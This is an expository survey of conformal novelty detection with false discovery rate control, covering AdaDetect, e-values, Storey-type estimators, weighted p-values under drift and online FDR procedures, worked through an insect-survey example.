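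FDR also gives all aliens equal weight as discoveries. If a batch contains 900 easily detected pieces of debris, a target of 10% allows about 100 false alarms. The taxonomist might then find only known species among the flagged insects, even though the procedure met its target. Removing debris before computing the p-values would avoid this, provided the removal rule is fixed in advance and also applied to the calibration specimens.

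## Learning the novelty score from the batch under test

Bates and colleagues train their scoring function only on nominal inputs, so it can only flag inputs that would be unusual for known species. An unknown species that looks typical can still stand out in a batch, because specimens like it make up a larger share of the batch than of the nominal sample.

Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) make use of this excess in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*. Their method, AdaDetect, learns its score from the unlabelled batch and still controls the FDR. For a batch of m inputs, it has four steps:

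1. Split the clean sample into a training part of k inputs and a calibration part of ℓ inputs.
2. Pool the calibration part with the batch.
3. Train a classifier to separate the training part from the pool. An input's score is the estimated probability that it came from the pool.
4. Rank each batch input's score among the ℓ calibration scores to get a p-value, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

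Aliens occur only in the pool, so a good classifier gives them higher scores. The last step is equivalent to choosing the lowest threshold t at which

(m/(ℓ + 1)) × (1 + calibration scores at or above t) / (batch scores at or above t)

is at most β. This ratio estimates the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the batch and the calibration part each have 1,000 specimens and β is 10%. If nine calibration specimens and 100 batch specimens reach t, the ratio is just under 10%, so AdaDetect can flag all 100.

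### Why the classifier may see the test inputs

A classifier trained to separate the batch from the whole clean sample could memorise the batch. Every nominal specimen in the batch would then score higher than the calibration specimens, making the p-values invalid. AdaDetect gives the calibration specimens and the batch the same label during training, and requires that their order not affect the result. Overfitting therefore raises the scores of calibration specimens and nominal batch specimens alike.

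Swapping a nominal batch input with a calibration input leaves the scoring function unchanged. If these inputs are exchangeable, so are their scores, and Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values are then PRDS. The proof no longer holds if this symmetry is even slightly broken. For example, scoring each input by its distance from the average of the clean sample breaks the symmetry if that average includes the calibration inputs but not the batch.

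The FDR is at most (1 − α)β, as with a score trained on separate data. Marandon and colleagues also show that it equals (1 − α)β whenever β(ℓ + 1)/m is a whole number. For example, with a batch of 1,000 specimens, 9,999 calibration specimens, and α and β both at 10%, the FDR is exactly 9%, regardless of how good the classifier is.

The theorem assumes that scores have no ties and that, given the aliens, the nominal inputs in the clean sample and the batch are exchangeable. Exchangeability is weaker than the independence that Bates and colleagues required. For instance, it allows a random measurement error that shifts every specimen by the same amount.

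### The best score is a density ratio

Let f_0 and f_a be the densities of nominal inputs and aliens. Flagging a small region of feature space adds aliens in proportion to f_a and false alarms in proportion to f_0. The owner should therefore start with the regions where f_a/f_0 is highest. Marandon and colleagues prove that thresholding this ratio gives the highest recall of any score at a given *marginal* FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. Marginal FDR is close to ordinary FDR when there are many alarms.

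AdaDetect's classifier never sees a pure sample of aliens, but this does not affect the ranking it tries to learn. If a fraction γ of the pool is alien, the ratio of the pool's density to the nominal density is

1 − γ + γ × f_a/f_0,

which rises with f_a/f_0 for any γ above zero. Suppose the training part has 4,000 specimens, and the calibration part and the batch have 1,000 each, with 100 aliens in the batch. Where aliens are 20 times as dense as nominal specimens, an ideal classifier gives a 49% probability of belonging to the pool, although a batch specimen there has a 69% chance of being alien. Where there are no aliens, the classifier gives 32%. The probabilities are wrong as estimates of novelty, but only their order matters, so the owner does not need to know α.

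A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, approaches this ranking if it is flexible enough and has enough data. A support vector machine (SVM) does not, because the ideal solution for its hinge loss only indicates which side of a boundary an input lies on.

### Digits, stars and small samples

Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on six data sets at a target FDR of 10%. Each test used 5,000 clean inputs, 4,000 of them for training, and a batch of 1,000 inputs that contained 10% aliens. On MNIST, the nominal inputs were handwritten 4s and the aliens were 9s. The table gives mean recall over 100 runs. The first detector in the table learned only from nominal inputs, and the others are versions of AdaDetect.

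| Data set | Isolation Forest, nominal inputs only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, neural network | AdaDetect, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 76% | 85% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 52% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 11% | 40% |
| MNIST | 0% | 3% | 1% | 52% |

The average FDR never exceeded 10%. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, raised AdaDetect's recall on MNIST to 93%, with an FDR of 9%. A detector using the same kind of network but trained only on 4s caught 3% of the 9s, so the gain came mainly from learning what the batch contained rather than from better image features.

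The choice of classifier made a large difference to the results, but the FDR guarantee does not show which one to use. Marandon and colleagues propose choosing by a form of cross-validation. It divides the training part again, runs each candidate on a trial problem in which the pool serves as the batch, and keeps the candidate that raises the most alarms. This choice does not depend on the order of the points in the pool, so the guarantee still holds. Tuning the neural network this way raised recall from 52% to 74% on KDDCup99 but lowered it from 80% to 76% on the credit card data.

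They also searched for variable stars in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, using four colour measurements per star. The labelled data contain 92,658 non-variable stars and 483 variable ones, and the two groups overlap slightly. Half of the 100 stars in each batch were variable, so with a target of 5% the theorem limited the FDR to 2.5%. AdaDetect with a random forest had the highest recall, well above that of a score based on distance from the average star. A method that estimates each star's probability of being nominal from fitted densities found no variable stars.

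However, half of each batch was novel, whereas variable stars make up only 0.5% of the full data set, so a batch of 100 drawn at random would usually contain none. Marandon and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler detector trained only on nominal inputs may do better when novel inputs are very rare.

### Adding labelled aliens

Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) developed *integrative p-values* to use any aliens a taxonomist has kept from earlier surveys. In outline, the method gives each specimen two preliminary p-values, one for how well it fits the nominal sample and one for how well it fits the labelled aliens. It then divides the first by the second and ranks this ratio among those of the calibration specimens.

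Suppose two specimens both have a nominal p-value of 0.05. One fits the earlier aliens well, with a p-value of 0.5, so its ratio is 0.1. The other resembles neither group, and its second p-value of 0.02 gives a ratio of 2.5. The first specimen now has much stronger evidence against it than the second. The final ranking uses only nominal specimens, so the p-value remains valid even if future aliens look nothing like the labelled ones, but misleading labels reduce recall. By contrast, unrepresentative labels would void the recall guarantee of the threshold set at the lowest of 59 alien scores.

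### Full conformal e-values

AdaDetect's alarms depend on how the clean sample is split, so a researcher could try several splits and report the most convenient one. Splitting also leaves fewer specimens for training and for calibration. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) avoid the split in *Full conformal novelty detection*. Their simplest version trains an outlier detector on the clean sample and the batch together, without indicating which specimens came from which, and then uses the entire clean sample for calibration. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR.

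A more flexible version trains a separate scoring function for each batch specimen. Training must treat that specimen and the clean ones alike, but it can use the rest of the batch in any way. The owner can choose a different detector for each specimen. Each p-value is still valid on its own, but the p-values need not be PRDS, and Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exceeds its target false discovery rate.

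They therefore use *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the specimen is nominal, so a large one is evidence of novelty. With n clean specimens, a batch specimen that reaches the threshold t gets

e = (n + 1) / (1 + clean scores at or above t),

and any other specimen gets zero. The threshold comes from the same estimated share of false alarms as in AdaDetect, with all n clean specimens in place of the calibration part. The *e-BH procedure* then finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kβ), and flags the k specimens with the largest e-values.

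Suppose the batch and the clean set each contain 1,000 specimens, and again nine clean specimens and 100 batch specimens reach t. Each of those 100 batch specimens has an e-value of 1,001/10, or 100.1. With β at 10%, the limit for k = 100 is 100, so e-BH flags all 100.

If e-BH flags k specimens, each false alarm adds 1/k to the share of alarms that are false. For each flagged specimen, 1/k is at most β/m times its e-value. Nominal e-values average at most 1, and a share 1 − α of the m specimens is nominal, so the FDR is at most (1 − α)β. This proof does not require the e-values to be independent or PRDS.

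This robustness can reduce recall, but Lee and colleagues recover some of the lost recall by boosting the e-values. If a batch specimen is nominal and is pooled with the n clean specimens, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 specimens in the pool. The owner can therefore calculate how much to raise its e-value without breaking the limit on the e-value's average. The boosted procedure flags everything the original flags, and sometimes more.

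In simulations with only 150 clean inputs and 50 measurements per input, the simplest full-data version had higher recall than methods that split the sample, and AdaDetect had the lowest. Aliens made up 20% or 40% of each batch and were more widely scattered than nominal inputs, which probably favoured detectors that look for unusual inputs. With thousands of clean inputs, AdaDetect had clearly outperformed such detectors, so the better choice seems to depend on the size of the clean sample and on how aliens differ from nominal inputs.

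Lee and colleagues also applied the flexible version to prompts for language models. The clean sample contained 2,000 benign prompts, and each batch had 80 benign and 20 malicious ones. They combined three ways of turning text into numbers with four sizes of Isolation Forest to get 12 candidate detectors. For each prompt, the method blended the three most promising detectors. Over 1,000 repetitions at each of four FDR targets from 10% to 40%, its recall was close to that of the best single full-data detector chosen in hindsight, and generally higher than that of the best split-sample detector.

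The experiment shows that automatic selection can work without labelled attacks. It doesn't show how well the method works against people trying to evade it, because the malicious prompts were drawn at random from an existing collection. The benign prompts in each batch came from the same pool as the clean sample, but Lee and colleagues point out that benign prompts collected from a selected group of people may differ from those of ordinary users, which would invalidate the FDR guarantee.

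### Estimating the nominal share more closely

Storey's correction allows more alarms when aliens are common, but its estimate of the nominal share depends on the chosen cut-off λ.

Gao and Roquain (2026), in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, take the smallest of the estimates over a range of λ. The smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, so they multiply it by a correction factor, computed by simulation, that approaches 1 for large samples. This *min-Storey* estimate can still be too high if some aliens look more typical than most nominal inputs, as handwritten digits did to the network trained on clothing, because these aliens get large p-values and count as nominal. The *interval-min-Storey* estimator instead uses the interval of p-values that contains the fewest inputs for its width. It also needs a cap on the p-values that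 can raise an alarm.

Gao and Roquain compared the estimators on simulated batches of 1,000, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a true nominal share of 50%. All the procedures in the table control the FDR.

| Estimator | Mean estimate of the nominal share | Mean number of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 100% | 99.7 |
| Storey, λ = 0.2 | 85% | 105.6 |
| Storey, λ = 0.5 | 82% | 106.8 |
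| Storey, λ = 0.8 | 96% | 101.2 |
| Min-Storey | 79% | 107.6 |
| Interval-min-Storey | 71% | 112.6 |

The best estimator raised 112.6 alarms, 13% more than the uncorrected procedure. Even if every alarm were correct, they would cover only 23% of the 500 aliens, so a better estimate of the nominal share cannot make up for a weak score.

The new estimators also tended to have the highest recall in two tests on CIFAR-10, one of which treated animals as nominal and vehicles as alien. The scores came from a classifier that predicted all ten classes, including the alien ones, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the estimators detect classes that nobody has labelled.

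Gao and Roquain prove that, for fixed scores, their procedures match the recall of any similar procedure with a different estimator as sample sizes grow. For conformal p-values, the result becomes informative only at sample sizes far larger than those used in practice. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000, its allowance for error in the nominal share is at least 11, although a share cannot exceed 1.

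### Using known structure

An owner may know something about how the inputs in a batch relate to one another, and Zhao and Sun (2025) designed a test for batches where this structure is informative. In the survey, for example, aliens might be more common at one site, so a moderately unusual specimen from there would deserve more suspicion than the same specimen from elsewhere.

Another option is to localise the p-value by comparing each specimen only with similar ones. A 9 mm larva may be unusual among larvae but not among all specimens. Ranking it among the calibration larvae gives a valid p-value if a nominal larva is exchangeable with them. The disadvantage is a smaller calibration set. If only 99 of 999 calibration specimens are larvae, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

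### Bounds at every threshold

Controlling the FDR at 10% limits only the average share of false alarms, and the guarantee requires the target to be chosen in advance. If the owner tries 5%, finds too few alarms and switches to 10%, the guarantee no longer applies. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems by bounding the actual share of false alarms in the batch at hand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every p-value cut-off at once, so the owner can look at all the results before choosing a cut-off.

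The method relies on the fact that the joint distribution of nominal p-values depends only on the sample sizes, provided that scores have no ties. A computer can simulate them from uniform random numbers without knowing anything about insects:

1. Simulate many purely nominal batches and record, for each cut-off, the share of p-values at or below it.
2. Find a curve that lies above the simulated shares at every cut-off in a fraction 1 − δ of the batches, with a small allowance for the finite number of simulations.
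3. At each cut-off, multiply the height of the curve by m to bound the number of false alarms, and divide by the number of alarms observed.

Suppose the curve allows at most 25 false alarms at a cut-off of 0.01 in a batch of 1,000, and 100 specimens have p-values that low. With δ at 10%, the owner can be 90% confident that no more than a quarter of these alarms are false.

A curve based on Massart's inequality adds the same amount at every cut-off, which is more than necessary at small cut-offs because the number of p-values below them varies less. Song and colleagues use curves that narrow near zero. They also tighten the bound by using the fact that each additional alarm can add at most one false alarm. For example, if at most three of the first 20 alarms are false, at most eight of the first 25 are. The bounds hold for scores learned from the batch as long as the nominal scores remain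 exchangeable, so they can be used with AdaDetect.

### Why recall has no guarantee

Marandon, Lee, Gao and their colleagues could all measure recall because their test data had labels for the aliens. A new batch has no such labels. A theorem that allows any alien distribution also can't guarantee useful recall, because unknown species may have exactly the same measurements as known ones.

The power analysis for AdaDetect therefore compares its recall with that of the best classifier in a chosen class, which may be poor. The analysis assumes independent inputs and enough calibration data to produce small p-values. If the training and calibration parts are similar in size to the batch, it also requires the alien fraction α to be much larger than √(V/m), where V is the VC dimension of the class and m is the batch size. For a linear classifier with nine measurements, V is 10, so ignoring constants,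 a batch of 1,000 requires an alien fraction well above 10%. At α = 1%, the batch would need far more than 100,000 specimens. The condition appears conservative, since AdaDetect did well on several data sets with α at 10% and batches of 1,000. But the owner can't tell from an unlabelled batch whether AdaDetect will do as well on it.

The bounds of Song and colleagues come closest to a statement about recall. If at most 25 of 100 alarms are false, the detector has caught at least 75 aliens. Those could be nearly all the aliens in the batch or a small minority, and unlabelled data provide no general upper bound on the total.

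## Reweighting when the known classes drift

Conformal p-values bound the false alarm rate only if the known classes look the same at deployment as in the calibration set. Suppose the owner of the insect survey collects the calibration set in autumn, when 95% of known insects are mature larvae and 5% are young larvae. The detector has seen few young larvae, so it gives them high scores. At a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate on this set, 2% of mature larvae and 62% of young larvae raise an alarm. In spring, half of the known insects are young larvae, and the same threshold has a false alarm rate of 32%, although no new species has arrived.

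A larger calibration set does not help. Gazin (2024), in *Asymptotics for conformal inference*, shows that as both samples grow, the share of nominal inputs with a p-value of t or less approaches

1 − F_dep(F_cal⁻¹(1 − t)),

where F_cal and F_dep are the distribution functions of nominal scores in the calibration set and at deployment. This equals t for every t only if the two distributions match. Drift can also make a detector too cautious. In one of Gazin's examples, calibration scores are exponential with a mean of 1 and deployment scores are exponential with a mean of 1/3. A test at the 5% level then has a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, so it meets its bound but catches fewer aliens than it could.

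### Weighted conformal p-values

The usual correction gives each calibration input a weight w(x), the density of nominal inputs at deployment divided by their density in the calibration set. This corrects for *covariate shift*, a change in how often each kind of nominal input occurs. For a new input x with score s, the weighted p-value is

p = (w(x) + sum of w(x_i) over calibration inputs with s_i ≥ s) / (w(x) + sum of all w(x_i)).

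With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing.

In the spring survey, young larvae are ten times as common as in the calibration set, so their weight is 10. Mature larvae get a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. If the calibration set contains 950 mature larvae and 50 young ones, each group has a total weight of 500. Suppose four young and two mature calibration larvae outscore a new young larva. Its ordinary p-value is 7/1,001, or 0.007, which looks like strong evidence of novelty, but its weighted p-value is (10 + 40 + 1.05)/1,010, or 0.051.

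The ranking argument for ordinary p-values still works if it uses weights. If we pool a new nominal specimen with the calibration specimens and ignore which is which, each member's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, rather than equal as it was under exchangeability. A nominal specimen therefore still has a p-value of t or less with probability at most t.

Suitable weights exist only if every kind of nominal input that occurs at deployment could also have appeared in the calibration set. If the autumn sample could not contain young larvae, no weighting would make it represent spring. Reweighting would also fail if the owner installed a new lamp that darkened every photograph. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that reweighting cannot correct for regions outside the calibration data, and that it addresses changes in frequency rather than changes in what counts as normal.

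### Why the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee fails

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, construct a case in which weighted p-values lack the positive dependence (PRDS) that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof relies on. They find that this property is likely to fail when inputs with high anomaly scores also have high weights. Young larvae in spring have both.

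The table shows what happens to two nominal specimens if a calibration set of 100 larvae contains more young larvae by chance. The first specimen is young and scores higher than the whole calibration set. The second is mature and scores lower than every young calibration larva and ten of the mature ones.

| Young larvae among the 100 | p-value of the young specimen | p-value of the mature specimen |
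|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The extra young larvae raise the total weight, which lowers the first p-value, but they also outscore the mature specimen, which raises the second. With equal weights, the total is fixed, so this cannot happen.

The failure may matter little in practice. Jin and Candès prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR in the limit of a large calibration set if the weights are bounded. The procedure also controlled the FDR in all their experiments.

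### Weighted Conformalized Selection

For an exact guarantee with finite samples, Jin and Candès propose *Weighted Conformalized Selection* (WCS). For a batch of m inputs, the version for novelty detection works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted p-value p_j of each input j.
2. For each j, recompute the p-values of all the other inputs as if j belonged to the calibration set. The new p-value of another input is the total weight of the members of this enlarged set that outscore it, divided by the set's total weight.
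3. Set the p-value of j to zero, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to it and the recomputed p-values, and let R_j be the number of inputs flagged.
4. Keep j as a candidate if p_j ≤ βR_j/m.
5. Draw a random number ξ between 0 and 1. Find the largest r for which at least r candidates have ξR_j ≤ r, and flag those candidates.

Step 2 restores the independence that the weights removed. If j is nominal and we know only the enlarged set, not which member is j, then p_j is independent of the recomputed p-values and therefore of the cut-off in step 4, so j adds at most β/m to the FDR. Summing over the nominal inputs gives an FDR of at most (1 − α)β, where α is the alien fraction. The theorem requires independent inputs and exact weights.

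Step 5 is necessary because each candidate has its own R_j. Suppose four candidates have R_j of 3, 4, 4 and 8. The last one passed on the assumption that there would be eight alarms, but there are only four candidates. The procedure flags all four if ξ is at most 0.5, three if ξ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and none if ξ is higher. The owner can avoid the randomness by fixing ξ at 1, which is equivalent to applying e-BH with an e-value of m/(βR_j) for each candidate, but this would flag nothing in the example. In a simulation by Jin and Candès with 250 calibration units and 100 test units, the fixed version never selected anything, so they recommend the random one.

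In simulations where the nominal inputs had drifted in a known way, WCS kept the FDR below (1 − α)β at all alien fractions tested, from 10% to 50%. Each input had 50 measurements, and the calibration set and each batch contained 1,000 inputs. Recall was nearly identical to that of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same weighted p-values. A second experiment used records of 41,188 marketing calls by a bank, treating the 11% that succeeded as aliens and sampling the test set so that it contained more older, married, educated and housed people. The two procedures disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 test inputs. A detector trained only on unsuccessful calls had much lower recall than a classifier trained on both kinds, so the quality of the score mattered far more than the choice between the procedures.

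These experiments compare ways of using weights. To show what happens without weights, Hennhöfer and colleagues made the nominal inputs of the Shuttle data drift along their main direction of variation. The average FDR exceeded its 10% target, and weighting brought it back under control.

### A floor under the p-values

A specimen's own weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its p-value. Even if it outscores every calibration input, its p-value cannot be lower than

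w(x) / (w(x) + sum of all w(x_i)).

If all 999 calibration inputs and the test input have weight 1, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the calibration weights still sum to 999 but the test input has weight 50, it rises to 50/1,049, or about 0.048. In a batch of 1,000 with β at 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could then flag this input only if it flagged at least 477 inputs in total, however strange this one looked.

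Uneven weights also reduce how much information the calibration set carries. A common measure is the *effective sample size*,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The 1,000 autumn larvae with spring weights have an effective sample size of about 190, because 50 specimens have half of the total weight. If a taxonomist identified about 190 known insects from the spring survey, the owner would have an unweighted calibration set that is roughly as useful.

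*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) calls the effect of the floor *resolution collapse*. A standard remedy multiplies the test input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the floor but causes *variance inflation*. If the input with a weight of 50 outscored the whole calibration set, its p-value would be drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.048, so at a cut-off of 0.01 the detector would flag it only 21% of the time.

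Hennhöfer and Preisach proposed fitting a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores and reading the p-value from its tail. They compared the methods on nine data sets, with 20 random splits each, about 5% aliens in each test set and a target FDR of 10%. The table gives mean recall on six of the data sets. All the weighted methods used WCS.

| Data set | Calibration inputs | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, randomised | Weighted, smooth curve |
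|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 41.7% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 35.0% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | 2,199 | 25.9% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 7.7% |

On WDBC, weighting alone reduced recall from 28% to zero. On Satellite, which had more calibration inputs, recall fell only from 25.9% to 24.9%. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe random splits and no added drift, so the ideal weights would have been equal. The results therefore show how much recall weighting can lose when there is no drift to correct. The estimates for the smallest data sets are rough, since a WBC test set held only about three aliens.

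The smooth curve had the highest recall of the weighted methods, apart from the tie on Musk, and its average FDR never exceeded 11.2%. But, like the curves fitted to unweighted scores, it has no finite-sample guarantee, even with WCS.

### How weights can explain a new species away

The owner rarely knows the weights. The usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and use

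w(x) = (probability of deployment / probability of calibration) × (calibration inputs / deployment inputs).

As Gazin's definition makes explicit, the correct weight for a novelty test compares nominal inputs with nominal inputs. The classifier sees all deployment inputs, including the aliens, so it estimates

(1 − α) × (correct weight) + α × (alien density / calibration density).

AdaDetect ranks inputs by essentially the same ratio of deployment to calibration density that reweighting uses, but a high ratio counts as evidence of novelty in AdaDetect and of drift in reweighting.

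Suppose the known insects have not drifted, but an unknown species makes up 10% of the survey. All its members have a combination of size and colour found in only 1% of known insects, and the detector gives insects with this combination the highest scores. The estimated weight is 0.9 + 0.1/0.01, or 10.9, for insects with this combination and 0.9 for all others. Ten of 1,000 calibration specimens have the combination, and five of those score higher than a typical member of the unknown species. Weighting raises that member's p-value from 0.006 to 0.065.

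With β at 20%, the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag nearly all 100 aliens in a batch of 1,000, along with about 20 known insects. If the owner uses the estimated weights, WCS treats the whole deployment mixture, including the aliens, as nominal. The theorem of Jin and Candès then implies that WCS raises any alarm in at most 20% of batches. More unlabelled data would not help, because it would only bring the weights closer to the density ratio for the whole mixture.

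Aliens unlike anything in the calibration set are limited by the floor instead. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an insect a 98% probability of coming from deployment, its weight is 49. The strangest insects therefore get the highest floors. Hennhöfer and Preisach limit this by clipping weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles, but clipping also undercorrects real drift.

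Errors in the weights can cause false alarms. Jin and Candès prove that if the estimated and correct weights differ by at most a factor of γ, the FDR of WCS is at most about γ²β in a large batch. With γ at 1.5 and β at 10%, the bound is 22.5%. They assume the owner estimates the weights from data independent of both the calibration set and the batch.

The direction of the error in the weights also matters. *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) uses weighted p-values to certify that a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one with a desired property. Its error bound shows that false certifications come from weights that are too low for high-scoring calibration inputs or too high for low-scoring ones. Aliens in the deployment data usually cause the opposite error in the weights, so the owner sees few alarms and no sign that anything is wrong.

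Laghuvarapu and colleagues recommend, among other checks, comparing the weighted average of a feature in the calibration set with its average in the new batch. This check assumes that the batch contains no positives (here, aliens), so weights fitted to an unknown species as if it were drift will pass it. Another check creates artificial drift among labelled data, for example by calibrating on known insects from one site and testing on known insects from another. It can show whether the estimation method works on drift alone, but not whether aliens have distorted the weights for the current survey. The owner can also vary the weights within a plausible range and see which alarms remain.

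### What separates drift from novelty

Without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot distinguish a novel class from drift in the known classes. Any deployment sample within the range of the calibration data could consist entirely of known insects whose frequencies have changed. Martingales, which accumulate evidence from a stream of p-values, can detect a change but not determine which of these caused it.

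This problem doesn't arise if the owner knows the weights from how the data were collected. Jin and Candès give the example of a reference set of normal bank transactions that analysts have rebalanced between men and women. The sampling rates determine the weights, so nobody has to estimate them from data that may contain fraud.

The weights can instead depend only on a few recorded variables, such as life stage. Suppose 50% of the known insects in the survey are young, all the aliens are young, and aliens make up 10% of the survey. The share of young insects is then 55%, and their weight is 11 instead of 10. This error is small, and an unusual body shape cannot affect the weights. But the owner has to assume that insects of the same life stage have not changed in other ways. Aliens that differ from known insects only in life stage would also go undetected.

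A limit on the weights also helps. Wald and Saria's assumption that rare known events have a bounded frequency in the new data in effect limits them. In the unknown-species example, 10.9% of deployment insects have a combination found in 1% of known ones. If no kind of known insect can become more than five times as common, known insects account for at most 5 percentage points of that 10.9%, so at least 5.9% of the survey is alien.

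*Open-set label shift* is the more specific assumption that the proportions of the known classes may change and a new class may appear, but the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. Suppose there are two known species, A and B, and two ranges of measurements in which the new class never occurs.

| | Range 1 | Range 2 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 60% | 10% | 30% |
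| Species B | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Deployment sample | 30% | 33% | 37% |

If a and b are the shares of A and B in the deployment sample, then 0.6a + 0.2b = 0.30 and 0.1a + 0.5b = 0.33. The only solution is a = 30% and b = 60%, which leaves 10% for aliens. An input's weight is an average of the factors by which each species' frequency among nominal inputs changed between calibration and deployment. Each species counts in proportion to the probability that a calibration input with the same measurements belongs to it.

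Range 1 alone would not be enough, because a = 50% and b = 0% also gives 30% there, with half the sample alien. In general, the calculation needs at least as many independent alien-free measurements as there are known classes. When nominal inputs did not drift, irreducibility made the smallest alien fraction the true one. It is not enough when they do drift, because an assumed increase in one known species can account for some of the aliens, while an assumed decrease in another offsets the surplus this creates elsewhere.

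The label shift assumption also fails if a known species changes in appearance, as larvae do when they mature. Treating each life stage as a separate class would fix this, but would require life-stage labels and more measurements free of novel species.

### Fixed weights and a bounded loss of validity

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2023) weights the calibration inputs without trying to correct the drift exactly. As Gazin notes, the weights are fixed before anyone looks at the data. They might decrease with the age of a calibration input. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the new input has a weight of 1.

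Barber and colleagues bound the resulting loss of validity for prediction sets, and the bound carries over to alarms. For a nominal input and independent data,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t + 2 × sum of v_i d_i,

where v_i is the weight of calibration input i divided by the total weight, including the new input's. The *total variation distance* d_i is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the distribution of input i and under that of the new nominal input. Old inputs may be far from the current distribution, but they do little harm if their weights are small.

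Suppose the owner adds one known insect to the calibration set every day, and the nominal distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per day. The table compares equal weights with weights that shrink by 1% for each day of age.

| | 999 insects, equal weights | Weights of 0.99 to the power of age in days |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the false alarm rate of a 5% test | 15% | 7% |
| Lowest possible p-value | 0.001 | 0.01 |

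Faster discounting tightens the bound when drift is steady, but it leaves fewer effective calibration inputs and raises the floor.

The bound is not very informative when drift is sudden. The total variation distance between the autumn and spring larvae is 0.45, so with equal weights the bound on the false alarm rate of a 5% test is about 95%, although the actual rate is 32%.

These weights do not depend on the features of deployment inputs, so an unknown species cannot distort them. However, the bound depends on how fast the nominal distribution changes, and estimating that rate from unlabelled data would again risk confusing drift with novelty. A taxonomist could identify periodic samples to provide evidence about the rate, and the owner could add the known insects among them to the calibration set.

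The bound is also much less useful for controlling the FDR than for a single test. In the discounted example, drift adds the same 2 percentage points at every cut-off. That is tolerable at a cut-off of 5%, but at 0.1% it raises the bound to 2.1%, 21 times the nominal rate. In a survey of 10,000 specimens, the bound would then allow about 210 false alarms instead of ten, more than the 100 aliens the survey might contain.

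## Testing inputs one at a time in a stream

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and its weighted versions need the p-values of a whole batch before they flag anything, and some systems cannot wait that long. Suppose an automatic trap photographs insects one at a time and, before the next one arrives, must either keep the insect for a taxonomist or release it. Each decision is final, and nobody knows how many insects will come.

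The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a p-value is at or below a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.001, about one nominal insect in 1,000 raises a false alarm for as long as the trap runs. The share of alarms that are false then depends on the alien fraction α and the recall, and the owner knows neither. Running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on short batches delays the decisions and bounds the FDR only within each batch.

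Online FDR procedures flag individual inputs in a stream, while conformal test martingales accumulate evidence that the stream as a whole has changed.

### A budget for false alarms

*SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) describes the online FDR problem. Before the t-th p-value arrives, the algorithm sets a *test level* c_t using only what happened earlier, then raises an alarm if the p-value is at most c_t. The FDR must stay at or below the target β at every point in the stream.

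A nominal input raises an alarm with probability at most c_t, so the sum of the test levels bounds the average number of false alarms. This suggests an estimate of the share of alarms that are false:

(c_1 + … + c_t) / max(1, number of alarms so far).

A procedure called LORD++ keeps this estimate at or below β. In effect, it has a budget. Every test spends its own level, and every alarm after the first adds β to the total that the procedure may spend. The owner chooses a starting budget w, below β, and a decreasing sequence γ_1, γ_2, … that sums to 1. If alarms occurred at times τ_1, τ_2, …, the next level is

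c_t = wγ_t + (β − w)γ_(t−τ_1) + β(γ_(t−τ_2) + γ_(t−τ_3) + …).

The table shows a run with β = 10%, w = 5% and γ_j proportional to j^(−1.6). *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses these settings for several of its simulations.

| Insect | p-value | Test level | Alarm? | Estimated share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
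| 1 | 0.410 | 2.19% | No | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.72% | Yes | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.270 | 2.56% | No | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.96% | Yes | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.620 | 4.92% | No | 5.7% |
| 6 | 0.030 | 1.81% | No | 6.6% |

The level jumps after each alarm and then falls. The sixth insect would have raised an alarm if it had arrived one place earlier, so whether an input raises an alarm depends on when it arrives as well as on the evidence.

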